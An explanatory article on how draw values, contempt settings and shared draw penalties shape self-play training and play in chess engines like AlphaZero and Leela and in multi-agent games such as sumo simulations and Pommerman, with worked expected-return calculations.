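A draw is informative when it differs from the predicted result. Suppose AlphaZero's network gives a position the value −0.5 and the player to move goes on to draw. The target is 0, so training raises the value of that position and of similar ones. Over many games, the network learns which inferior positions a player can defend and which superior positions are not good enough to win. In policy-gradient training with a baseline of −0.5, the same draw has an advantage of +0.5, so training makes the defender's moves more likely.

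If AlphaZero's network already gives a position a value of 0, a draw produces no error in its predicted result. A network that predicts the probabilities of a win, draw and loss separately, as Braun's does, can still learn from the draw. If it gave the draw a probability of 10%, the result supplies log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.3 bits of information, compared with only 0.03 bits at 98%. A program that draws nearly all its games soon learns to expect draws, so further draws provide very little information.

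The search supplies information that doesn't depend on the game's result. In AlphaZero's training formula, the term for the move probabilities, −π·log p, does not contain the result, z, so the network learns from the search's move choices in drawn games just as in decisive ones. This matters because a game may be drawn only because the players avoided many losing moves. In tic-tac-toe, after X opens in a corner, a search can show that O must take the centre even if O does so in every game. Without a search, policy-gradient training can teach this only if O tries the other squares and loses.

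Braun's measurements show how much search can add to what the network has already learned. With the network held fixed, raising the search from 200 to 1,600 simulations a move increased the program's score against the same opponent from 32% to 75%. A 600-simulation search agreed with a 10,000-simulation search on the best move in only 72% of positions, so searching deeper could still correct its choices.

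The search can make such corrections only when moves differ in value. In Braun's program, each simulation at a position follows the move with the largest sum of Q, the move's average value so far, and a term proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits to it. If every move has the same Q, only the second term affects the choice, and the search spreads its visits so that 1 + N is roughly proportional to P. The search then returns about the same probabilities it started with, and the network learns almost nothing from training on them.

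The search can return move probabilities close to the network's own both early and late in training. At the start, the network cannot yet tell good positions from bad ones, so moves differ in value only where the search reaches the end of a game. Near the end, many positions have several moves that keep the draw, and the search does little to favor those that a weaker opponent would find harder to answer. An experiment by Braun suggests that such targets can hurt training, although it was not about draws. A controller reduced the search in positions where it predicted that a deeper search would change little. The shallow searches stayed close to the network's own probabilities, and the program ended up 60 to 100 rating points weaker than in comparable training without the controller. Braun's tentative explanation is that easily predicted targets may teach the network little.

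Search targets also cover only the positions that self-play reaches. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) cites Trudeau and Bowling's finding that starting every game from the initial position can leave important later positions with little training. Two copies of a program that draw by following familiar lines seldom reach the positions where a different opponent might go wrong. The same paper cites Zhou and Riis, who argue that AlphaZero-style programs can become strong enough to beat their opponents without learning perfect play. So a long run of draws may mean only that both copies have the same gaps in their knowledge.

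## How much a draw is worth: draw values and contempt

A direct way to discourage draws is to reward them less. Let d be the draw value when a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, so ordinary scoring has d = 0. Lowering d makes a player accept more risk.

### The draw-value threshold

Suppose a player can take a certain draw or try a risky line that wins with probability p, loses with probability q and otherwise draws. The risky line has an expected return of

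p − q + (1 − p − q)d.

It beats the certain draw if this is greater than d. Collecting the terms in d gives p − q > (p + q)d, so the risk pays when

d < (p − q)/(p + q).

With p = 0.3 and q = 0.4, the threshold is −0.1/0.7, or about −0.14. At d = 0 the player takes the draw, because the draw is worth 0 and the risky line is worth −0.1. At d = −0.2 the risky line is worth −0.1 + 0.3 × (−0.2) = −0.16, which is better than −0.2, so the player chooses it even though it loses four games for every three it wins.

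The threshold depends only on the ratio of wins to losses, because the games a line draws are worth exactly as much as the certain draw. A line with p = 0.03 and q = 0.04 therefore has the same threshold as any other line with that ratio. Equivalently, the player must expect to win at least a share (1 + d)/2 of the decisive games.

| Draw value d | Share of decisive games the player must win |
|---|---|
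| +0.5 | more than 75% |
| +0.2 | more than 60% |
| 0 | more than 50% |
| −0.2 | more than 40% |
| −0.5 | more than 25% |
| −1 | more than 0% |

Usually the player is choosing between two lines whose results are both uncertain. If the lines have draw probabilities D₁ and D₂, changing the draw value from 0 to d changes the difference between their expected returns by d(D₁ − D₂). For two chess openings that end in draws 58% and 53% of the time, a draw value of −0.2 changes that difference by only 0.01. A draw value has a large effect only when the player can choose between lines with very different draw rates.

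A one-sided draw value gives d to one player and −d to the other, which keeps the game zero-sum. If a draw is worth −0.2 to White, it is worth +0.2 to Black, who now gives up a draw only for a line where Black wins more than 60% of the decisive games. White looks for complications and Black tries to avoid them, so the draw rate falls only if White can create complications that Black cannot avoid. A shared draw penalty would make both players avoid draws, but the game would no longer be zero-sum.

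### Why perfect play in chess does not depend on the draw value

In a game without chance or hidden information, with perfect play from both sides, every line is certain to end in a win (p = 1), a loss (q = 1) or a draw. The threshold is +1 for a winning line and −1 for a losing line, so a perfect player makes the same choice for every d between −1 and +1.

The minimax calculation also shows that perfect play depends only on the order of loss, draw and win, because each step depends only on which value is larger. Moving the draw from 0 to −0.2, or even to −0.9, leaves it below a win and above a loss, so every comparison comes out as before. In the tic-tac-toe position from the first section, O draws by taking an edge and loses by taking a corner, so O should take the edge even if a draw is worth −0.9 to O.

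The distances matter when chance decides part of the result. In a game with dice, even a perfect player may have to choose between a draw and a line with p = 0.3 and q = 0.4. The distances can also matter when players choose in secret. Suppose two players each secretly pick heads or tails. The first player wins if the picks differ and loses if both are tails. If both are heads, the game is a draw, worth d to the first player and −d to the second. The first player's best policy is to pick heads with probability 2/(3 − d), which is 67% at d = 0 and 62.5% at d = −0.2.

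In chess, p and q come from the players' mistakes. A program that cannot calculate a sharp position to the end must treat the result as uncertain, and its draw value affects whether it enters that position. As self-play removes the mistakes, the probabilities in each line move towards 0 or 1 and the draw value loses its influence. If chess is a draw under perfect play, a one-sided draw value above −1 may delay the rise in draws during training, but perfect players would still draw every game.

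### Armageddon scoring

Armageddon scoring counts a draw as a loss for White (−1) and a win for Black (+1). This changes how each player ranks the results, so perfect play can change as well. White should give up a draw for any line with some chance of winning, however often it loses. Black has no reason to play for a win when a draw is available.

Armageddon chess counts a draw as a win for Black, so its minimax value must be +1 or −1. If ordinary chess is a draw, Black wins Armageddon chess under perfect play. Decisive games give little information when the same side nearly always wins. AlphaZero won 18 or 19 of its 1,000 games as White at one minute a move. Under the Armageddon rule, Black would win about 98% of those games, and the variance of the return would rise from about 0.02 to about 0.07, still far below the variance of 1 in a balanced game without draws. AlphaZero would play differently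 under that rule, so these figures show only how unbalanced the starting point is.

In practice White needs compensation, such as extra thinking time. Leela Chess Zero's developers suggest treating a time advantage in Armageddon as 30 to 100 additional rating points, and say that must-win settings make little sense for the strongest players. Another remedy is to change the rules to weaken Black. In the TalkChess thread *AlphaZero No Castling Chess*, a poster reports a match between two chess programs in a variant that restricts castling. White won 98 games, lost 9 and drew 69. Armageddon scoring would give White 98 of the 176 points, or 55.7%, compared with 75.3% under ordinary scoring.

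The same ordinary score can correspond to different Armageddon scores. If Black never wins, an ordinary score of 75% means White wins half the games and draws the rest, so the Armageddon score is even. Black's nine wins change this, because White then needs more wins to reach the same ordinary score. The poster therefore disputes using 75% as the dividing line.

A program can adopt the armageddon rule, which counts a draw as a win for Black, without new training if it can estimate the probability of a draw. In the TalkChess thread *centipawn score taking armageddon into account*, a programmer describes converting an evaluation into probabilities, adding the draw probability to Black's win probability, and converting the result back into an evaluation.

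### What a single expected score leaves out

When a draw is worth 0, AlphaZero's single value, v, is 0 both for a dead draw and for a position that each side wins half the time. If a draw is instead worth d = −0.2, the dead draw is worth −0.2 and the other position is still worth 0, but v alone doesn't distinguish the two. A program that has only v can therefore apply the new draw value only where its search reaches a finished draw.

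A win-draw-loss output removes this problem. The network estimates three probabilities, W, D and L, and the program calculates W − L + dD for whatever draw value d it uses. A sample Leela Chess Zero output for an opening position is 39.5% wins, 32.4% draws and 28.1% losses, so v = 0.114. A position with 11.4% wins, 88.6% draws and no losses has the same v. At d = −0.2, the first position is worth +0.05 and the second −0.06.

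Leela's developers added this output in February 2019, and all networks from July 2019 onwards have it. Their examples include two drawn games from a superfinal of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the match between a season's two best programs. In game 53, Stockfish evaluated the position as 0.0 from move 22 on, while Leela gave both sides solid winning chances and put the probability of a draw below 50% until move 50. In game 71, Leela predicted a draw from early on. Two drawn games are not enough to judge whether Leela's probabilities were accurate. That would require taking many positions with similar predictions and counting how often each result occurred.

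The three probabilities also measure how easily a position can go wrong for either side, which the chess blog ChessEngineLab calls sharpness. Its sharpness score rises with the chances of a win and a loss. In a TalkChess discussion of the formula, Oliver Roese points out that the simpler expression W·L/D ranks positions in the same order. This expression equals 0.34 for the sample position above and 0 for the quieter one, in which nobody loses.

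### Leela's draw score and the Armageddon test run

In March 2020, Leela's developers made the draw value adjustable. Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.24 has been released* (2020) describes separate settings for the side to move, the opponent, White and Black. For Armageddon, the user entered −100 for White and 100 for Black. To make the engine slightly reluctant to draw, the developers suggested entering 10 for the opponent, so that the search treats a draw as slightly good for the opponent. They later replaced the four settings with one, which Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters* defines from White's point of view, with 0 for ordinary chess and −1 for Armageddon.

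The announcement warned that the setting would probably have little effect on existing networks, because it changed the values used in the search but not the network's move probabilities. Those probabilities guide the search, and the network learned them from ordinary chess. A sharp opening move that is rarely played under ordinary scoring still receives few simulations, so the search may not show that the move is better under the new draw value.

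Training with a different draw value can also change the move probabilities. The developers tried this in a test run called T71.5, in which Leela played only Armageddon games. In 2023, they wrote that the draw score had not worked as well as they had hoped. It hardly changed which openings Leela chose, and White's slim winning chances from the normal starting position hurt Leela's performance in Armageddon.

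These complaints have different causes. When strong programs play each other, draw rates differ little between openings, and a draw value can affect play only through that difference. A better search or more training would not remove this limit. The difficulty in Armageddon comes from the starting position. The developers published no measurements for either complaint, so it is unclear how much the run changed Leela's play.

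### Contempt as an assumption about the opponent

Even with ordinary scoring, a draw against a weaker player can be a disappointing result. Elo ratings in chess predict a player's average score from the rating difference. If a draw counts as half a point, a player rated 400 points higher should average about 0.91 points per game, so a draw is 0.41 points below expectation.

Chess programs have long used contempt, which the Chessprogramming wiki's *Contempt Factor* defines as a draw score that reflects how much stronger or weaker the program is than its opponent. A stronger program values draws below 0 and a weaker one values them above 0. The wiki's example of too much respect for an opponent is a 1990 game between Échec and Mephisto. Échec valued a draw at about four pawns, so it repeated the position even though it had an almost won game.

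A draw value is a crude way to represent a weaker opponent, because the opponent's weakness changes how often each line wins and loses, not what a draw is worth under the rules. In the threshold example, playing someone who defends badly might raise the chance of winning, p, from 0.3 to 0.4 and lower the chance of losing, q, from 0.4 to 0.3. The threshold then rises from −0.14 to +0.14, so the risk is worth taking at the ordinary draw value of 0.

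The contempt method that Leela's developers released in 2023 changes the probabilities in this way. They described its settings in their announcement and the technical details in the discussion of the code. The formulas also appear in Ajedrecista's TalkChess thread *WDL contempt of Lc0 is inversely proportional to (drawelo)^2*, and they match the draw-margin model from the second section. With the draw margin set to 1, the method works as follows.

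1. The network estimates W, D and L for a position.
2. Leela converts these into an error scale s and an advantage x:

   s = 2 / [ln(1/W − 1) + ln(1/L − 1)]

   x = s · [ln(1/L − 1) − ln(1/W − 1)] / 2.

3. It adjusts s to the accuracy of the players. The user enters the draw probability that the network gives for the starting position, along with a target draw rate or a rating from which Leela estimates one. Higher ratings mean a smaller s.
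4. It shifts x in favour of the stronger player, by an amount that grows with the rating difference.
5. It converts the new x and s back into three probabilities, and the search uses these in place of the network's own.

Leela's default evaluation uses the same unit as x, so it can be compared with Stockfish's. The developers note that removing one of Black's edge pawns from the starting position is worth about one unit.

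The shift in step 4 is larger in sharp positions. Ajedrecista takes the formula from a blog post and gives the contempt effect as s², where s is the error scale, so doubling s makes the shift four times as large. One way to understand the square is to treat a game as a series of difficult decisions with independent errors. The weaker player's expected extra losses and the variance of the total error, which is proportional to s², both grow in proportion to the number of decisions.

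This example compares a quiet move with a sharp one, with the players' accuracy unchanged. It assumes a shift of 0.2s² in the program's favour against a weaker opponent, and an equal shift against the program when the opponent is stronger.

| Move | Win / draw / loss from the network | Value, equal opponent | Value, weaker opponent | Value, stronger opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 10% / 84% / 6% | +0.040 | +0.052 | +0.028 |
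| Sharp | 35% / 30% / 35% | 0.000 | +0.146 | −0.146 |

A draw is worth 0 throughout. The quiet move is slightly better against an equal opponent, but the sharp move is much better against a weaker one because its error scale is about 1.62, compared with 0.40 for the quiet move.

Like the draw score, contempt doesn't change the network's move probabilities, so the developers recommend searching at least 10,000 positions before trusting the result. With fewer, Leela tends to suggest the usual main lines. The separate search-contempt algorithm changes the search itself. Ecosyste.ms' *Search-contempt implementation of Leela Chess Zero* lists it as a modified version of Leela.

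### The cost when the opponent is not weaker

A program might play the sharp move in the table because it assumes a weaker opponent. If the opponent is actually equal, the program gives up 0.04 in expected score. If the opponent is stronger by the margin it was assumed to be weaker, the program gives up 0.174. Both losses come from misjudging the opponent's strength, since the program still maximises its ordinary expected score.

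The developers warn that increasing the contempt setting gradually leads to "overplay". Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* adds that suggestions from more extreme settings may be unsound at the highest level. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler saw this when he set Leela to play White against an opponent rated 400 points lower. It proposed very unusual opening ideas, and other strong programs given the resulting positions tried to escape into a worse but defensible endgame. Sadler recommends continuing the game with a program that uses the same contempt setting. That makes the idea easier to explore, but it doesn't test whether the idea is good, because the later moves are chosen under the same assumption as the original one.

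Even accurate ratings could produce the wrong amount of contempt. The developers reported in 2024 that the original version miscalculated the effect of rating differences between players rated below 2800. To simulate a game between players rated 2700 and 2300, a user had to enter 2750 and 2550. The corrected version also fixed a bug that had reduced contempt when using networks that predicted high draw rates. The same rating difference still has less effect between highly rated players, who make fewer mistakes to exploit.

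Leela Chess Zero's published tournament settings include a contempt of 0 for a TCEC superfinal, where the opponent is unlikely to be weaker. In the season 23 superfinal, for example, Stockfish beat Leela by 27 wins to 10, with 63 draws. Against a stronger opponent, a user can set a negative contempt, and according to Sadler, Leela then looks for solid lines.

If contempt makes a program better against weak opponents and worse against strong ones, a single rating cannot describe its strength. A poster called Michel made this point in the TalkChess thread *Contempt and the ELO model*. In the same thread, Kirill Kryukov said that for each program, he estimates a separate slope showing how its performance varies with the rating gap.

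In self-play, both copies are equally strong, so if both use positive contempt, each chooses moves on the false assumption that the other will make more mistakes. They would probably play sharper games and draw less often, but a program trained on these games could learn values that are too optimistic for lines that a careful opponent would refute.

### Language models that changed the value of a draw

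In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) let language models adjust draw values themselves. The models played chess against Stockfish set to reduced skill levels. Their parameters stayed fixed, but between rounds they could review their training games and rewrite notes and programs for later use. Several models wrote chess engines, which then chose the moves.

The score was 100(W + 0.5D)/N, where W and D are the numbers of wins and draws in N games, so a draw had its usual value, halfway between a win and a loss. But a game that reached the 300-ply limit counted as a loss for the language model, whatever the position on the board.

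Claude Fable 5 reached this limit in a sixth-round game and scored 0. It then rewrote its engine so that the value of a draw rose as the game neared the limit, from 60 centipawns at ply 170 to 900 centipawns at ply 280. A hundred centipawns are worth about one pawn, so near the end the engine preferred a draw to an advantage of eight pawns.

In ordinary chess this would be a serious mistake, much like Échec's. It made sense under this scoring rule because an advantage was worth nothing unless the engine could turn it into a win in time. Let c be the probability of winning before the limit, and suppose the game otherwise ends in a loss, either on the board or at the limit. Then p = c and q = 1 − c, so the threshold is 2c − 1. With d = 0, playing on is better than a draw only if c exceeds one half. An engine four pawns ahead with 20 plies left may have little chance of delivering checkmate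 in that time.

The return for a draw stayed the same throughout the game, but the number of centipawns it corresponded to changed, because a given advantage on the board led to fewer wins as the limit approached. Raising the draw value corrected an evaluation that did not otherwise account for the limit.

In a later game, in round 18, the engine used these draw values from ply 227 until Stockfish made a mistake on move 124. The engine then won by checkmate on move 136, shortly before the limit. Singh and colleagues attribute the win to Stockfish's mistake and say the rule only kept the game going until then.

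Claude Opus 5 made the draw value depend on the position. Its engine valued a draw at +120 centipawns when it was behind by at least 250 centipawns, and at −90 when it was ahead by at least that much. For smaller deficits and leads of at least 80 centipawns, the values were +40 and −40. According to a comment in the code, the reason was that the engine had earned half a point in each of three training games by repeating the position when it was losing.

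In a game from the nineteenth round, Opus 5's engine first tried to repeat moves. Later, with an evaluation of −663 centipawns, it gave away its queen with check. When Stockfish took the queen, the engine had no legal move and was not in check, so the game was drawn by stalemate. The engine scored half a point when it would probably have scored 0 without the sacrifice.

The special draw value was less clearly necessary. An engine that values a draw at 0 would already choose stalemate over a position worth −663. Raising the value to +120 changes a direct choice between a draw and another position only when the other position is worth between 0 and 120, though it can also affect comparisons deeper in the search. Singh and colleagues did not replay these games without the draw rules, so their examples explain the engines' choices but do not measure how many points the changes gained.

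## Penalising both players for a draw

Some designers have given both players a negative return for a draw instead of using a one-sided draw value. They did this mostly in simulated fights and video games, where agents might otherwise learn to avoid each other.

### Why an untrained agent learns to wait

Suppose an untrained agent can attack or wait, and its opponent waits. An attack wins 5% of the time. In 20% of attacks the agent defeats itself, for example by falling over or standing too close to its own bomb. The other 75% end in a draw, as does waiting. If a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, attacking has an expected return of −0.15 and waiting has an expected return of 0, so policy-gradient training makes attacks less likely.

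Waiting is then a local optimum, meaning that no small change to the policy improves it, even though a very different policy would do better. An agent that had mastered the attack might win 40% of the time and defeat itself 5% of the time, for an expected return of +0.35. But the agent can master the attack only by trying it, and training makes attempts rarer before they begin to succeed, which leaves the agent fewer to learn from.

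Playing against a copy makes this worse. When the opponent attacks and the agent waits, the agent wins 20% of the games and loses 5%, so waiting earns +0.15 on average. Training then reinforces waiting because of wins from the opponent's blunders. Once both copies have stopped attacking, every game is a draw and the agents can learn nothing more from the results. *TABX* (2026), which describes a combat simulator for training teams of agents, likewise notes that a return of −1 for losing often makes agents avoid combat.

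With p = 0.05 and q = 0.20, the draw-value threshold from the previous section is −0.15/0.25 = −0.6. Attacking pays only if a draw is worth less than that. The expected gain from attacking instead of waiting is

p(1 − d) − q(1 + d).

Lowering d increases the first term and decreases the second. At d = −1 the second term disappears, because an agent that defeats itself is penalised no more than it would be for drawing.

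### Sumo with a penalty for draws

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged "ant" and a simulated humanoid to compete in several physical games. In sumo, an agent wins by knocking its opponent down or pushing it out of the ring. The winner received +1000 and the loser −1000, and both received −1000 for a draw. Both agents also received −1000 in a race to opposite goals if neither reached its goal.

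In *CompetEvo*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used a milder penalty in their version of sumo, in which training can also change the length and thickness of an agent's legs. A win was worth +2000, a loss −2000 and a draw −1000 to each side. The researchers introduced the draw penalty "to encourage confrontation" and warned that agents might otherwise not learn aggressive behaviour.

On a scale where a win is +1 and a loss is −1, Bansal and colleagues value a draw at −1, and Huang and colleagues value it at −0.5. With a draw value of −1, the gain from attacking is 2p, which is positive whenever p is above zero. With a value of −0.5, the gain is 1.5p − 0.5q, which is positive only if p exceeds q/3. The table applies both values to the untrained agent above.

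| Return for a draw | Draw value d | Attacking pays if | Expected return, waiting | Expected return, attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | p > q | 0 | −0.15 |
| Huang and colleagues | −0.5 | p > q/3 | −0.50 | −0.525 |
| Bansal and colleagues | −1 | p > 0 | −1 | −0.90 |

The milder penalty narrowly fails in this example because p (0.05) is less than q/3 (0.067). It may still have worked in the actual sumo training, where nobody measured p and q. Huang and colleagues trained their agents in basic movement for about 100 rounds before the fights began, which probably raised p and lowered q.

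Even the stronger penalty, d = −1, gives an untrained agent almost no reason to attack if its attacks rarely succeed. The penalty removes the reason to wait, but if the agent wins only one attack in a thousand, the gain from attacking is 0.002. Bansal and colleagues considered a win by random actions extremely unlikely in most of their games because the agents could not yet walk.

Neither paper compares training with and without the penalty. Bansal and colleagues tested the effects of early exploration rewards, the choice of opponents, random variation in the environment, and training several agents together. Huang and colleagues compared agents whose bodies could change with agents that had fixed bodies. Agents in both projects learned to fight, but these experiments do not show how much the penalty contributed.

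Draws still occurred in Bansal and colleagues' sumo games, even at d = −1. They published win rates for matches between agents trained against different selections of past opponents. In each pairing, the two win rates add up to less than 100%, and the remaining games were presumably draws. Across the pairings, these games averaged about 18% of the total for humanoids and 22% for ants.

### Pommerman and the agents that never place bombs

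Pommerman is a research version of the video game Bomberman. Four agents start in the corners of an 11×11 board, and an agent can eliminate another only with a bomb, which explodes after ten steps. The blast also kills the agent that placed the bomb if that agent is still within reach. *Pommerman* (Resnick, Eldridge and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the environment, describes a local optimum in which an agent learns never to place bombs so that it will not blow itself up. Placing bombs correlates strongly with losing. Two standard learning methods failed against the default opponent unless they had very large batches of data and extra rewards during play.

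Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2019), in *Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS*, calculated how dangerous a bomb is to an agent that moves at random after placing it. On a typical starting board, the agent has a 38% to 46% chance of dying in its own blast, depending on its corner. If the chance is 40% for each bomb, the agent has only about an 8% chance of surviving five. In a long corridor, only one of the 5⁹ (about 2 million) possible action sequences gets the agent to safety.

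If a single bomb decides whether the agent wins, dies or draws, then q, the probability that it dies, is about 0.4. With a draw value of d = 0, placing the bomb raises the agent's expected reward only if the agent wins more than 40% of the time. At d = −0.5 this threshold falls to 13%, and at d = −1 any chance of winning is enough.

Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and Taylor (2019), in *Action Guidance with MCTS for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, scored a tie as −1, the same as a loss, in a two-player version of Pommerman on an 8×8 board. They still describe never placing bombs as a local optimum that agents commonly learn, but they take this claim from Resnick and colleagues and do not measure how often it happened under their own rewards, so it is weak evidence that the penalty fails.

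A penalty of −1 for a draw might not stop an agent from waiting, because many learning methods discount later rewards. They multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Kartal and colleagues used γ = 0.999 in what appear to be the same experiments. At the start of the game, a tie at the limit of 800 steps then counts as only −0.45, while death from a bomb ten steps later counts as −0.99. If q is 0.4, placing a bomb early is better than waiting only when it wins more than about 15% of the time.

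Players can also tie because they lack the skill to win, and a penalty does not give them that skill. Kartal and colleagues tested a tree search without a neural network against an opponent that stood still. The search seldom blew itself up, but it also failed to hit the opponent, so too many games ended in ties. Its simulations looked only a limited number of steps ahead, so for most of the game they probably did not reach the penalty at the end.

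Huynh, Cao and Wu (2024), in *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman*, also penalised ties, in games between two teams of two. Each eliminated enemy was worth +1, and the agent's own death and a tie were worth −1 each. During the first stage of training, they combined this game reward R with a small exploration reward e for placing bombs (+0.005) and picking up items (+0.1):

reward = αe + (1 − α)R, with α = 1 − tanh(1.2x).

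Here x is the average number of enemies eliminated per game. For an agent that has never eliminated anyone, x = 0 and α = 1, so neither a tie nor its own death lowers its reward. Once it averages one elimination per game, the game reward has a weight of 83%. The tie penalty therefore gains influence only as the agent learns to use bombs, so the exploration reward more likely explains why it started placing them.

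Huynh and colleagues compared this schedule with one that reduced α steadily over time. Both agents learned to beat a motionless opponent after about 5 million steps, but the agent trained on the steady schedule got stuck on the next opponent, which moved and dodged bombs. They were testing how to phase out exploration rewards and did not vary the tie penalty.

### What the penalty does to the players' incentives

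When each player receives a penalty of d for a draw, their returns add up to 2d instead of 0. The average return over both players is therefore d times the draw rate. With d = −0.5, an average of −0.2 in a training log means 40% of the games were draws.

If a draw gives both players a negative reward d, both prefer a fair coin toss for the win, which has an expected return of 0, to a certain draw. They therefore share an interest in making draws less common, even by gambling. This can affect training without any communication between them. If reckless charges lead to quick wins that are equally likely for either side, policy-gradient training makes such charges more likely in both copies. An increase in decisive games therefore does not show that the agents have learned to attack well.

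The penalty also changes the value of defence. Since L = 1 − W − D, a player's expected return is

W − L + dD = 2W + (1 + d)D − 1.

When a draw is worth d = −1, the same as a loss, only the probability of winning matters. Suppose a player under attack can defend, which draws 80% of the time and loses 20%, or counterattack, which wins 5% and loses 95%. The counterattack is worth −0.9 whatever the value of d, because it never leads to a draw. Defending is worth −0.2 with d = 0 and −0.6 with d = −0.5, so it is the better choice in both cases. With d = −1, defending is worth −1, so the player should counterattack.

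At d = −1, a draw scores the same as a loss, so training on the result cannot teach a weaker player to defend for a draw when it cannot win. The stronger player then practises against opponents that leave themselves open, and may learn attacks that fail against a careful defender. With Huang and colleagues' value of −0.5, a draw scores better than a loss, but only by a quarter of the difference between a loss and a win, compared with half under ordinary scoring.

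### Which zero-sum guarantees no longer hold

In one example, two players each secretly choose to attack or wait. If both wait, the game is a draw, and if both attack, each wins half the time. If only one attacks, the attacker wins 20% of the time, defeats itself 60% of the time and draws the remaining 20%. The table gives the expected returns, with the first player's return first.

| First player / second player | Draw worth 0 | Draw worth −1 to both |
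|---|---|---|
| Wait / wait | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| Attack / wait | −0.4, +0.4 | −0.6, +0.2 |
| Wait / attack | +0.4, −0.4 | +0.2, −0.6 |
| Attack / attack | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

When a draw is worth 0, a player who waits gets at least 0 whatever the opponent does, and neither player can guarantee more. With the penalty, the best reply to a waiting opponent is to attack, which yields −0.6 instead of −1, and the best reply to an attacking opponent is to wait, which yields +0.2 instead of 0. The game now has three equilibria, or pairs of policies where neither player gains by changing policy alone. In two of them, one player attacks and the other waits. In the third, each player attacks with probability 2/3 and has an expected reward of −0.2.

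In a zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives the first player the same payoff, the minimax value, and gives the second player its negative. In the penalised game, however, the first player gets −0.6, −0.2 or +0.2, depending on the equilibrium. Players who learn equilibrium policies separately in a zero-sum game are also in equilibrium when they play each other, but in the penalised game, two players who each learned to wait for the other to attack would both get −1.

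An equilibrium policy in a zero-sum game guarantees at least the game's value against any opponent. In the penalised game, a player who attacks with probability 2/3 expects −0.2 in equilibrium. If the opponent switches to always waiting, the player's expected return falls to −0.73, while the opponent still gets −0.2. A good training result against a copy therefore no longer guarantees a good result against other opponents, even if training has reached an exact equilibrium.

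*Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (2025) describes agents that learned unequal roles of this kind. In a symmetric, non-zero-sum game, two agents had to reach their targets without colliding. One learned to go straight and the other to move out of its way, although it had seemed more natural for both to give way equally. The game had no penalty for draws, but it shows how the split can arise from training.

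Some algorithms depend on the game being zero-sum. Fictitious play, in which each player responds to the opponent's average past behaviour, approaches minimax play in two-player zero-sum games but can cycle forever in other games. A search that stores one value per position and reverses its sign for the other player would turn a draw worth −0.5 to one player into +0.5 for the other, penalising only one player. To penalise both, the program needs a separate value for each player, or estimates of the probabilities of a win, draw and loss.

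Like a one-sided draw value, a shared penalty does not affect perfect play in a deterministic game with full information, as long as both players still prefer a draw to a loss.

If a draw scores exactly −1, the same as a loss, O in the tic-tac-toe position from the first section has no reason to prefer an edge, which draws, to a corner, which loses. If a draw scores below −1, O does better by losing and X by winning, so perfect players would reach a decisive game that one of them loses on purpose.

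### Ways to encourage attacks without changing the return for a draw

The gain from attacking, p(1 − d) − q(1 + d), also rises if an attack becomes more likely to win (higher p) or less likely to lose (lower q). Several training methods change p and q and can leave the draw value, d, at 0.

Temporary exploration rewards can teach an agent the movements it needs before it can attack. Bansal and colleagues gave such rewards at every step and reduced them to zero over the first 10% to 15% of training. Agents trained this way clearly beat agents that kept the exploration reward throughout. In sumo, the agents that kept it learned only to stand and move towards the centre of the ring, even though their total reward also included the result of the match.

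The size of the standing bonus may explain this for the humanoids. An upright humanoid received +5 per step, and the discount factor was 0.995, so standing through a very long match was worth up to 5/(1 − 0.995) = 1000 before small deductions. That equals the reward for a win, and an agent that fought might fall over and lose the bonus. The draw penalty came only at the end of the match, so it was heavily discounted. Exploration rewards that last too long can thus create passivity. Some forms of reward shaping avoid this in theory, depending on how the designer builds them.

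A planner can make attacks less dangerous while the network is still learning. Kartal and colleagues ran 24 copies of the Pommerman game in parallel and used a shallow tree search to choose the moves in one of them. The network learned both to imitate those moves and to maximise its return. It learned faster than the same method without the search, against both a motionless opponent and a rule-based one. Doubling the simulations from 75 to 150 did not help, possibly because the slower search produced fewer examples.

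Peng, Pang and colleagues (2018), in *Continual Match Based Training in Pommerman*, changed the available actions to avoid the policy of never placing bombs. Their agent either placed a bomb or chose one of the 121 squares as a destination, and a path-finding program worked out the next step. An untrained agent that picks evenly among these actions tries to place a bomb on one step in 122, on average, compared with one in six under the original six actions. The agent became the best learning agent in the 2018 NeurIPS competition, but we cannot credit the new actions alone because it also trained in stages with different rewards and against a population of opponents.

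Training against varied opponents can interrupt a standoff in which two copies of an agent wait for each other. Bansal and colleagues compared sumo agents that trained only against the latest version of their opponent with agents that also met older versions. Humanoids that met opponents from the later half of training won 63% of their games against the other groups, while those that met only the latest version won 25%. For the ants, sampling opponents from the whole of training worked best, winning 50% of games compared with 34% for training against only the latest version. These results measure strength, so they do not show whether varied opponents made the agents less passive.

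*Territory Paint Wars* (2026) reports an even larger effect in a territory game. The agent won 21.6% of its games against a random player when trained without a mixture of opponents, and 77.1% when trained with one. Removing the ±1 reward for the final result raised the win rate to 87.1%, which suggests that the game's other rewards already gave the agent enough guidance. Each of the three figures comes from a single training run.

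Designers can also choose games or starting positions in which wins are common from the beginning. Li and colleagues score a draw as 0 for both sides and reject a generated game unless at least 25% of matches between two simple reference programs have a winner. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) also gives both players 0 when a game reaches the limit of 2,048 turns. In Generals.io, two players build armies on a partly hidden map and try to capture each other's base. An untrained agent almost never captures a base on a full-sized map, so the first training games placed the bases only two to six steps apart. The distance grew in five stages, up to 28 steps, each time the agent beat a random player in at least 60% of 512 test games.

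The resulting agent won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games on the public server and beat the two highest-rated human players in long series. Its self-play games averaged about 730 turns, far below the limit, so draws were probably uncommon by then. Straka and colleagues also compared the plain win-or-loss reward with a version that added rewards during play, with four training runs each. The added rewards gave a lead of 150 rating points after 24 hours and 90 after 48 hours.

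The Generals.io experiment did not include a draw penalty, so it does not show whether one would have helped, but it does show that self-play can produce a strong attacking agent without one. However, the obstacle in Generals.io was that early wins were rare. In Pommerman, the agent's own bombs also kill it, and starting the players closer together would not by itself make those bombs safer.

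## What happened when sports changed the points for a draw

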